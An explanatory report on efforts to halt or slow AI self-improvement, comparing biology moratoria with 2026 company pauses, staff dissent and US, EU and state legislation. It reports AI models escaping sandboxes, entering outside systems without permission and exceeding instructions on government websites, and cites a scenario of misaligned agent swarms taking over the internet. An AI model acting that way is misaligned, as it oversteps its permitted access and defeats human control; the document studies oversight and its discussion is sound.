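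In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and nine other American scientists published a letter in *Science* titled *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked colleagues throughout the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The scientists admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the delay would mean losing some worthwhile experiments. They also asked for an international meeting early the next year.

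Nobody could enforce the request to pause, and many scientists protested. Yet everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed, though not unanimously, to resume the work under strict rules.

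The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued those rules in July 1976. The rules matched precautions to the danger of each experiment. The riskiest work needed airlocks and showers, and some experiments had to use bacteria weakened so that, on average, only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Legislators proposed several laws, but none passed. NIH funded the vast majority of the research, so it could punish a breach by withholding money.

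Commercial interests strained these arrangements almost immediately. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, on behalf of Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had both signed the letter. In early 1977, researchers in San Francisco who were racing to clone the insulin gene used a carrier molecule that NIH had not yet certified. They kept working with the resulting clones for several weeks after discovering the mistake, though the clones were eventually destroyed. An observer in Boyer's laboratory found that among the young scientists there "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

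In 1978, Genentech, the company Boyer co-founded, built the human insulin gene from chemicals, which let it legally avoid the restrictions on natural DNA from animals and viruses. Late that year, NIH began to relax the guidelines as researchers came to think the danger was small.

The pause held, but it was brief, covered only two kinds of experiment and ended before anyone had a product to sell. Nobody found out whether scientists would have kept waiting if the evidence had pointed to real danger. The guidelines have lasted much longer. NIH proposed replacing them only in August 2026, in its *Request for Comment* (2026), and the new policy would still apply as a condition of NIH support.

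### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research alters viruses or other infectious agents in ways that can make them more harmful or infectious, often to predict how they might evolve or to prepare vaccines. In October 2014, the US government stopped releasing federal money for studies that would make influenza, SARS or MERS more harmful, or help them spread through the air between mammals. The health department, HHS, planned to use the pause to assess the risks and write a new policy. The government, not the researchers, imposed this halt and enforced it through funding. Two projects that had already won grants had to spend the money on other research, according to ASPR's *Research Reviews*, a page from the department's emergency preparedness office.

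NIH lifted the pause in December 2017 because the department had issued a framework for reviewing such proposals (*Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, 2017). Only four projects ever went through the department's review. Either very little research was dangerous enough to need it, or the definition missed some that was. Critics argued that the 2014 pause should have covered an NIH-funded study of bat coronaviruses involving the Wuhan Institute of Virology, but NIH reportedly concluded that the study did not meet the criteria (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The pause kept federal money from the projects that officials thought it covered, but people still disagree about whether it covered the right ones.

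A presidential order in May 2025 suspended federally funded work of this kind again. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, bars agencies from funding dangerous gain-of-function research. The definition covers seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, if the result could seriously harm society. Research that might produce one of these outcomes needs an independent review first. The suspension remains in force until agencies have issued their guidance, due by mid-January 2027, and set up the reviews.

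The new rules also require scientists who find that their work may have become dangerous to stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. A rule on AI self-improvement would need a similar requirement for abilities that nobody planned. Reviewers may check up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work falls outside the rules, and an institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

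Losing federal funding would be disastrous for most universities but would matter little to a company that receives none. The policy's drafters acknowledge that stopping all such research would take new legislation. Private institutions without federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that the American Society for Microbiology objected that the ban would weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks.

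### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of sperm, eggs or early embryos in a way that descendants can inherit. Well before 2018, most scientists regarded using it to start a pregnancy as unacceptable, but no international moratorium existed. That November, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. According to Scientific American, China had no specific penalty for doing this.

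He Jiankui served three years in prison. *The Criminal Law Regulatory Logic and Future Pathways of Gene Editing Technology* (Li, 2026) explains that China had relied mainly on administrative rules and ethical guidelines. In March 2021, however, China made implanting edited human embryos a crime, the Center for Genetics and Society reports. In 2024 it also prohibited all clinical research involving heritable editing, according to *China bans clinical research in germline genome editing as ‘irresponsible’* (Wei, 2024).

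No comparable authority covers the whole world. After He Jiankui's announcement, several leading scientists proposed an international agreement not to approve such pregnancies "unless certain conditions are met". The director of NIH supported them, but BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline* describes a divided field. In 2025, three scientific and industry societies asked for a ten-year moratorium (Foong, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*, 2025). They repeated the request that November in response to commercial efforts to normalize the practice (ISCT, *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025). He Jiankui is free and still does gene-editing research, without support from the Chinese government (Foong, *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing*, 2025).

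This restraint has no agreed end, and a single scientist was able to break it. His own government, China's, could have claimed a lead in the technology and joined a race, but it imprisoned him and tightened the law instead. A norm can survive a violation when the violator gains little that others feel they must match.

### Where AI differs

A halt to AI self-improvement would have fewer of these advantages. Biologists depended heavily on public money, but private companies pay for most frontier AI, so no single funder could enforce a halt as NIH enforced its guidelines. Martin cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5% of US economic output in 2027. With that much investment, a halt might harm the wider economy, and governments would hesitate to impose one.

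AI also has many more uses. Few laboratories want to make influenza more infectious, and a government can forbid it without affecting most medicine. But AI companies sell banks and hospitals the same coding agents that speed up AI research. A rule would have to forbid using these agents for that research while leaving them on sale, and an inspector might struggle to tell ordinary programming from work on a successor model.

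AI work is also easier to copy than virus or embryo research. Working with a dangerous virus requires a secure laboratory and trained staff, and editing an embryo for a pregnancy requires a clinic. But anyone who obtained a copy of a model's weights during a halt could keep improving the software around the model with fairly modest equipment.

The biggest difference is probably the reward for coming first. An edited baby gives a country no lasting advantage over others, but the first company to achieve RSI might gain a lead that nobody could close. The insulin race is a closer comparison. The rules there came under strain within a year of taking effect, even though the prize was only one drug and the beginnings of an industry.

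A halt limited to training the largest AI models would be easier in one respect than the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA work, because it would need far fewer participants. Graduate students were among the first to develop the DNA techniques, so that pause needed the cooperation of many scattered laboratories. Only a few companies can train a frontier model, though each would have to give up much more in a halt than the laboratories did.

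## What AI companies and their staff can restrain

Because so few companies work at the frontier, a small number of people could stop most of this work today without waiting for a law or a treaty. In 2026 some of them stopped parts of it. Every stop was meant to be temporary, and each company decided for itself when to stop and when to resume.

### Who can give the order

A training run is a job on a computer cluster, and the engineers who operate the cluster can end it at any time. They save copies of the weights during training, so the company can usually resume later with little loss. OpenAI has tried to make stopping faster and partly automatic. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes measures the company published on 18 November. OpenAI trains its most advanced models without an internet connection, and the job stops automatically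 if monitoring detects that a model has got online. Research jobs stop producing output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

Executives normally give that order, because they decide how the company uses its computers. They can also let a model run but forbid staff from using it for research on its successor, which interferes with self-improvement more directly.

A board of directors can overrule or dismiss executives. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and rehired him within the week (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*), after most of the staff had threatened to leave. Although the dispute was not about a particular training run, it showed that employees who act together can defeat a board's legal power when they side with the chief executive.

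Safety committees have had more say over releases than over training. In 2024 OpenAI gave a committee of its board the power to delay a model's release over safety concerns. But delaying a release does little to slow self-improvement if staff can already use the model internally. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* recommended an earlier check, which would require developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that standard an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to anticipate. Unless outsiders judge the documents, the company will be assessing the safety of its own training.

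### The pauses of 2026

| Announced | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | OpenAI and Anthropic | Some evaluations | Until they had added safeguards |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks |
| Late September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No date given |
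| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model in capabilities research | 14 days after training |

The earliest pauses followed incidents. In the summer, OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that models under test had escaped and got into outside computer systems without permission, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Then an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, a sealed-off testing environment. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The pause was partial, lasting two weeks and covering only some of the company's reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026).

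The September pause was broader. According to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, OpenAI halted training hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and said it expected to pause again as AI developed. The company's later account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), instead attributes the pause to a research model gaining limited internet access, and dates it from 20 September, several days before the public heard of it. Both reasons may be true, but outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's statements about when the pause began, what it covered and whether the new safeguards justified ending it.

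Anthropic's delay did not follow an incident. Amodei had called for a slowdown on 12 September in the first of his two essays on pacing. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly aligned as the one in the OpenAI incident, but more capable, could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the whole internet. He proposed three steps.

1. Each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with much the same access as employees, who would check its safety practices and report incidents.
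2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

One company could take the first step alone, and Anthropic committed to doing so. The second step would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult, presumably under competition law. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had raised a similar idea with his staff, telling them that he might coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals, though agreement could be hard to reach.

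In the second essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November. The company wanted time to better protect the weights and improve the model's alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also paused some model launches, while other research continued.

The 14-day wait applies to each model that "advances the frontier" and forbids only research aimed at making later models more capable. Staff may still use the new model for safety research. This distinction will be hard to enforce, since a model that finds errors in training code helps both kinds of research. Anthropic also decides which of its models advance the frontier.

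### How much time a delay gains

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate how long Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. The model produces a wide range of possible dates, and Lifland reports a median postponement of only 2 to 3 days. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the postponement.

Six weeks can shrink to a few days because research goes on in the meantime. A simple calculation, which is not the project's own, shows how. Suppose research runs at speed $v_0$ with a company's existing models and would run at speed $v_1$ with the new one. During a delay of $w$ days, the company still does work that would have taken $w v_0/v_1$ days with the new model, so it loses only

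$$w\left(1-\frac{v_0}{v_1}\right)$$

days. If the new model would make research 7% faster, a delay of 42 days costs a little under 3 days. If it would double the speed of research, the same delay costs 21. A pause therefore gains more time when AI is contributing more to research, provided that the company doesn't simply give the work to another model that is nearly as good.

The 14-day wait is shorter, but Lifland expects it to matter more if Anthropic keeps to it, because it would apply again to each new frontier model. His median estimate is that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same project's latest model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Amodei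 describes his proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", but they estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months.

The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much harsher. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres per hour through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He took Amodei's first essay as an offer to slow to 50, but after the second he thinks 85 is closer. He wants the driver to stop. Even if the process took six more generations of Claude, as he supposes, the waits would total only 84 days. Gould and Bostock's result suggests that the gain would be less than half that, because staff would keep working with the previous model.

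All these estimates rely on one group's model of a process that nobody has yet observed, so they are more useful as a guide to scale than as predictions. They also measure only how long capabilities are delayed. Security engineers get six more weeks to protect the weights from theft even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later. Whether the delay was worthwhile depends on what these engineers and alignment researchers achieve in that time.

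### What staff can do

Employees can object inside the company, which has worked at least once. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). The company had to weigh the model's greater persistence at finishing tasks against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". However, the objections delayed the model's release, and the company could have continued to use it internally.

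Employees can also resign in public. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, did so on 8 September 2026. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that Coxon thought their safety work was inadequate against the competitive pressure it faced, though he did not call it fake. He said researchers could see the danger but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also argued that private companies should not make this decision alone.

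Coxon left the industry altogether. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that he gave up stock options two months before they would have vested. His warning is therefore hard to dismiss as marketing.

Coxon's posts had 169 million views by 13 September, and his former colleagues largely agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought the company was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

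Amodei published his first pacing essay four days after Coxon's resignation. The resignation may have hastened the essay, but its detailed three-step plan was probably already in preparation. No company announced that it was stopping a training run because of Coxon. A single resignation hurts the person who leaves much more than the company, which can hire another researcher and has one fewer internal critic. A mass resignation would put more pressure on a company, as OpenAI's board learned in 2023 when most of the staff threatened to leave.

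Talking to outsiders can be risky for staff. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

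Without the investigation's findings, outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company has good reasons to protect secrets that could help a thief or a rival, but evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk. If staff don't know which conversations could get them fired, many will probably say less than the rules allow.

This affects whether anyone can verify a pause. A reader of StanislavKrym's post about Anthropic's delay wondered whether the company had merely finished one round of pretraining and would use its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that somebody would blow the whistle if the pause were a cover for racing ahead. That is plausible, but it relies on someone taking the kind of risk Coxon took. Embedded evaluators would be a safer source of information, and Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with them. They can report what they see,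 but the company still decides whether to stop.

### The case against self-restraint

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Future of Life Institute announced a statement condemning the company. The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the writer Rutger Bregman and co-founders of the AI companies xAI and Hugging Face. They want to "curb Anthropic's political influence" and reject its "reckless bid for technological dominance".

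The institute supports Tegmark's charge of hypocrisy over recursive self-improvement (RSI) by citing the company's record. In a leaked 2023 presentation, the company promised investors an algorithm for "AI self-teaching". In its 2026 filing for the share sale, it said it might "imminently" reach its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Earlier that year, when it withdrew its promise to pause, it also removed important tripwires for RSI from its safety policy, according to the institute.

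The withdrawn promise is the institute's best evidence. A company that sets its own tripwires can remove them as it approaches them, which is when they would have mattered. The institute is less convincing when it singles out Anthropic, which Tegmark calls the "most guilty" of the AI companies. OpenAI openly treats RSI as a goal, and much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own disclosures and from METR, which Anthropic invited in. If critics punish the company that discloses the most, other companies will have less reason to disclose anything.

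The companies reply that stopping alone would let somebody else take the lead. Amodei opposes a pause partly because he worries about authoritarian states, but also because he thinks AI's benefits are great and believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes OpenAI's response to July's staff statement. In it, OpenAI said that the world may at some point need to pace AI's advance, but did not commit to going first.

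Amodei also believes that a leading company can improve its rivals' safety practices, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that the strategy makes others race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. Since Amodei accepts that a company can still set an example from second place, Mowshowitz thinks the benefit to safety does not justify speeding up the race towards superintelligence.

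Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, laid out the companies' case against stopping alone. If things have an 80% chance of going well when your company moves quickly, but only a 60% chance when a rival does, then stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. But every company can make this argument. If three companies each consider themselves the safest, all three will keep going, although at least two of them must be wrong.

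The calculation also leaves out options between racing and dropping out, such as a short pause. Amodei says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company three months ahead would still be in front after a six-week delay. Fear of losing the lead is therefore a serious reason not to stop alone indefinitely, but a much weaker reason for the leader to refuse a short pause. A company in second place can less easily absorb a delay, though it has no lead to lose.

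### Shareholders

Investors can make restraint harder because they have paid for growth. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed on 19 November, the largest initial public offering on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. That gives them some legal room to accept a delay, but shareholders who dislike the decision can sell their shares.

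Investors didn't seem to dislike Anthropic's six-week delay. The company's share price had fallen below the $83 offer price the week before, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. On 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay, it rose 15.9% to close at $106.45. AI stocks had fallen after the calls for a slowdown in September, but this rise is some evidence that investors don't always punish caution. Prices move for many reasons, though, and investors may have decided that six weeks would cost Anthropic little. They might react very differently to a year-long pause.

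Commercial pressure can even make a pause easier. Siddiqui reports that demand for OpenAI's Astra models was so high in September that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company short of computing power gives up less by pausing training, because it may be able to use some of the same machines to serve paying customers. A pause alone is therefore weaker evidence of how much a company would sacrifice for safety.

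### How long restraint has lasted

By early December 2026, the only form of restraint over training that any company had completed was a short pause after an incident. OpenAI paused training twice, for two weeks and for eleven days. The pauses worked only in that training stopped and the company says it resumed with better safeguards. They did not prevent further trouble, since the second came about a month after the first.

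Anthropic's delay is more ambitious because no problem had forced it, but it still had weeks to run. Nobody outside the company had confirmed that it had observed a 14-day wait. Promises to stop at some future level of capability have the worst record, since Anthropic dropped its promise before having to act on it. No company has announced that it will completely stop using AI in its research.

Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety in January. If it did so while OpenAI was training a stronger model, it would give up a substantial part of its lead. No pause in 2026 clearly required it to do that.

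## What national laws can forbid

A government, unlike a company, can order every developer in its territory to stop on the same day. To stop self-improvement, it needs a law that covers models a company uses only internally, because a model can help build its successor without ever going on sale. The law must also let officials halt work, not just demand reports about it. In early December 2026, no law in force in the United States or the European Union clearly did both.

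### State laws on frontier AI

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it (Fortune, 2026). The framework must cover catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or destroys $1 billion of property.

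SB 53 covers companies' internal use of their models. A company's framework must address the risk that a model used internally evades oversight, and the company must regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessments of such risks. But the office cannot stop a training run. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a frontier developer. A company may also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. The law therefore did not prevent Anthropic from withdrawing its promise to pause.

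In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under the law. It claimed that OpenAI had broken its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that the company rated a "high" cybersecurity risk.

In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' hacking that summer. He accused the company of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026), and of stonewalling state investigations (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). Courts can order a defendant to end a public nuisance, so a judge could in principle restrict how OpenAI tests unreleased models. Such a restriction would interfere with the company's internal work far more than SB 53 does. But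 a lawsuit usually comes after the harm, and this one could take years.

New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators first passed a version that would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped the ban. Illinois has the third law. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), signed by legislators who sponsored the three laws, describes them as the strongest that any state has enacted. Yet on 3 September the signatories asked the companies to negotiate a pacing agreement immediately, because AI would probably advance faster than governments could act. They would have had much less need to ask if their laws already let the states slow self-improvement.

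### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from products that learn after sale. By default, it treats a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations as posing a systemic risk. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also make them restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

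The EU AI Act does not use the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI), but Recital 110 lists models that copy themselves or train other models among the possible systemic risks. A claim published by Stuff that the Act deals only with human misuse of AI is therefore too sweeping. A recital helps courts interpret the law but does not create a duty by itself.

The more serious gap is that the duties apply only to models on the European market. Recital 97 exempts a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, provided that those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could claim this exemption for a model that only designs successors. The Commission could reply that a model that builds the company's next product is essential to that product. Even if the Commission won that argument, its power to withdraw a model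 from the market would have little effect on a model that was never on the market.

### The American licence order of June 2026

In July 2026 the United States had no general requirement for developers to get authorisation before releasing advanced AI models, although Stuff reported that month that the most advanced American models would need it for at least the next few months. On 2 June the White House had issued an executive order setting up a voluntary review, in which a developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that the order expressly created no duty to obtain a licence.

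Ten days later, however, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Mythos and Fable models. Officials worried that users could bypass the safeguards and use the models for hacking. The department gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans that quickly, so it disabled the models for everyone. The department lifted the order on 30 June. Also in June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of organisations at the government's request. HSF Kramer questions how voluntary the review can be when the government might impose export controls on any company at short notice.

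The government had not relaxed its approach by December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) argues that a proposed law requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. It also reports that the SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

The order to Anthropic came closer to restricting internal research than any of the state laws. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order covered foreign nationals employed by Anthropic in the United States. For two weeks, the company needed a licence before a Canadian engineer, but not an American one, could use Mythos to work on its successor. The Commerce Department then exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos.

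Nationality is a poor basis for a limit on self-improvement, and the order might not have survived in court. The department had concluded in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have it. A customer with staff in Canada sued, but Anthropic chose to cooperate. The episode shows that the US government can make a company switch off a model within hours, though perhaps only because the company chose not to contest the order.

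### The Human Control Over AI Act

In September 2026, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, proposed the Human Control Over AI Act. The bill would ban models that recursively self-improve or that change their core objectives, containment or shutdown controls on their own. This description comes from Stan (2026), *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, which relies on a summary that Khanna gave to CNBC before introducing the bill.

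The second part of the ban is narrower and easier to defend. A model that rewrites its shutdown controls may be no more capable afterward, but people lose a means of stopping it. Hardly anyone needs an AI system to do this without permission, so forbidding it would obstruct little useful work. A ban on recursive self-improvement could obstruct much more, depending on how much ordinary research it covered.

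The ban would last until the federal government had safeguards in place and an agency had approved the activity. The proposal is therefore a conditional halt, and unlike many calls for a halt, it specifies who would decide. It does not settle how much risk the agency could accept. If Congress passed the ban but then failed to fund the agency, the halt would continue by default, while a lenient agency could approve every application.

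The new agency would concentrate on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. It would write safety rules, license both the training and deployment of models, and regulate advanced chips. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory and report directly to the agency. The agency would also set standards for kill switches and air gaps, which physically separate a computer from outside networks.

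A law could make it a crime for employees to disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment, and for anyone to knowingly deploy an unauthorised system. The threat of prison would give staff a strong reason to refuse a dangerous instruction, even at a company that treats fines as a business expense. It might also make someone who had switched off logging by mistake afraid to report it, so the law would need to protect people who reported such mistakes quickly.

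Khanna based the bill on conversations with AI safety nonprofits, including METR, rather than requests from AI executives. He wanted it to "give voice to the AI safety community". Khanna was still planning to introduce the bill when Stan's article appeared. Hashim and colleagues counted three serious frontier AI bills in Congress on 4 December, and Khanna's was not among them.

### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals

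Each of those three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Congress has shifted considerably on this since June, when a draft by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

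The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of the three. The version Obernolte introduced in July would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan's later revision still sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. This requirement could block a release, but it would not cover the company's internal use of the model.

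The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, comes closest to pacing. It would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people, and place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators could see internal models, so the government might learn of rapid self-improvement before any release.

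Most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, four months after the date by which OpenAI predicted RSI would arrive. That prediction may well be wrong, but a law meant to control the speed of AI should not depend on AI being slower than its developers expect.

Other bills address parts of the same problem. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down models that it considers too dangerous, as Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports. According to the Office of Congressman Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have federal scientists track how much AI research is done by AI. It would restrict nothing, but a regulator would need such measurements to enforce a limit on speed.

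*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new regulator is running. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that a bill in the United Kingdom would also ban superintelligence.

None of the American bills is law. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September.

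### California's December bills

On 7 December, the first day of California's new legislative session, Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, with Bonta's support. The bill would cap the share of computing power that the largest companies could devote to RSI, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Companies would also have to wait before using a new model internally to train others. The state's emergency services office would review both limits every three months, and independent evaluators would check the companies' monthly reports on computing power.

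A second account, Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), describes the limits as less automatic: the office could impose them after official findings that AI was advancing dangerously fast. Companies would then not have to restrict their work from the start, as they would under an automatic cap, because the state would first have to show that something was wrong.

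Another state senator, Jerry McNerney, introduced a bill to pause the development of RSI. KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the package would also require emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI. Both senators' bills would directly regulate work inside companies, which most earlier laws did not, but they have only begun the legislative process.

### One change to the training code

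Suppose an unreleased model rewrites part of the training code for its successor, making training 20% faster. An engineer reads the change, approves it and starts the training run. Such work is already routine at the leading companies. The table shows whether each law or proposal would forbid this.

| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Would it forbid the change? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | No, but the company must manage the risks of internal use |
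| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | No |
| EU AI Act | In force | No |
| Commerce Department's order to Anthropic | Lifted on 30 June | No longer; it could have blocked a foreign engineer |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Announced in September | Probably, without the agency's approval |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | No, but the regulator could block a dangerous successor |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | No, but releasing the successor would need approval |
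| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Only if it broke a limit on the growth of capabilities |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed | Only after an order from Homeland Security |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Proposed | Yes during the pause, if the successor counted as advanced AI |
| Keeping Human Control of AI Act (California) | Introduced on 7 December | Only if it broke the computing cap or the waiting period |
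| McNerney's pause (California) | Introduced on 7 December | It depends on how the bill defines RSI |

Khanna's bill might not treat the change as RSI. The engineer's approval would take it outside the ban under Anthropic's narrow definition, which requires full autonomy, but it would be banned under the wide definition that Gong and colleagues use. The company would still need a licence to train the successor, whoever had written the code, so the licensing rule could stop the work even if lawyers never agreed on what RSI meant.

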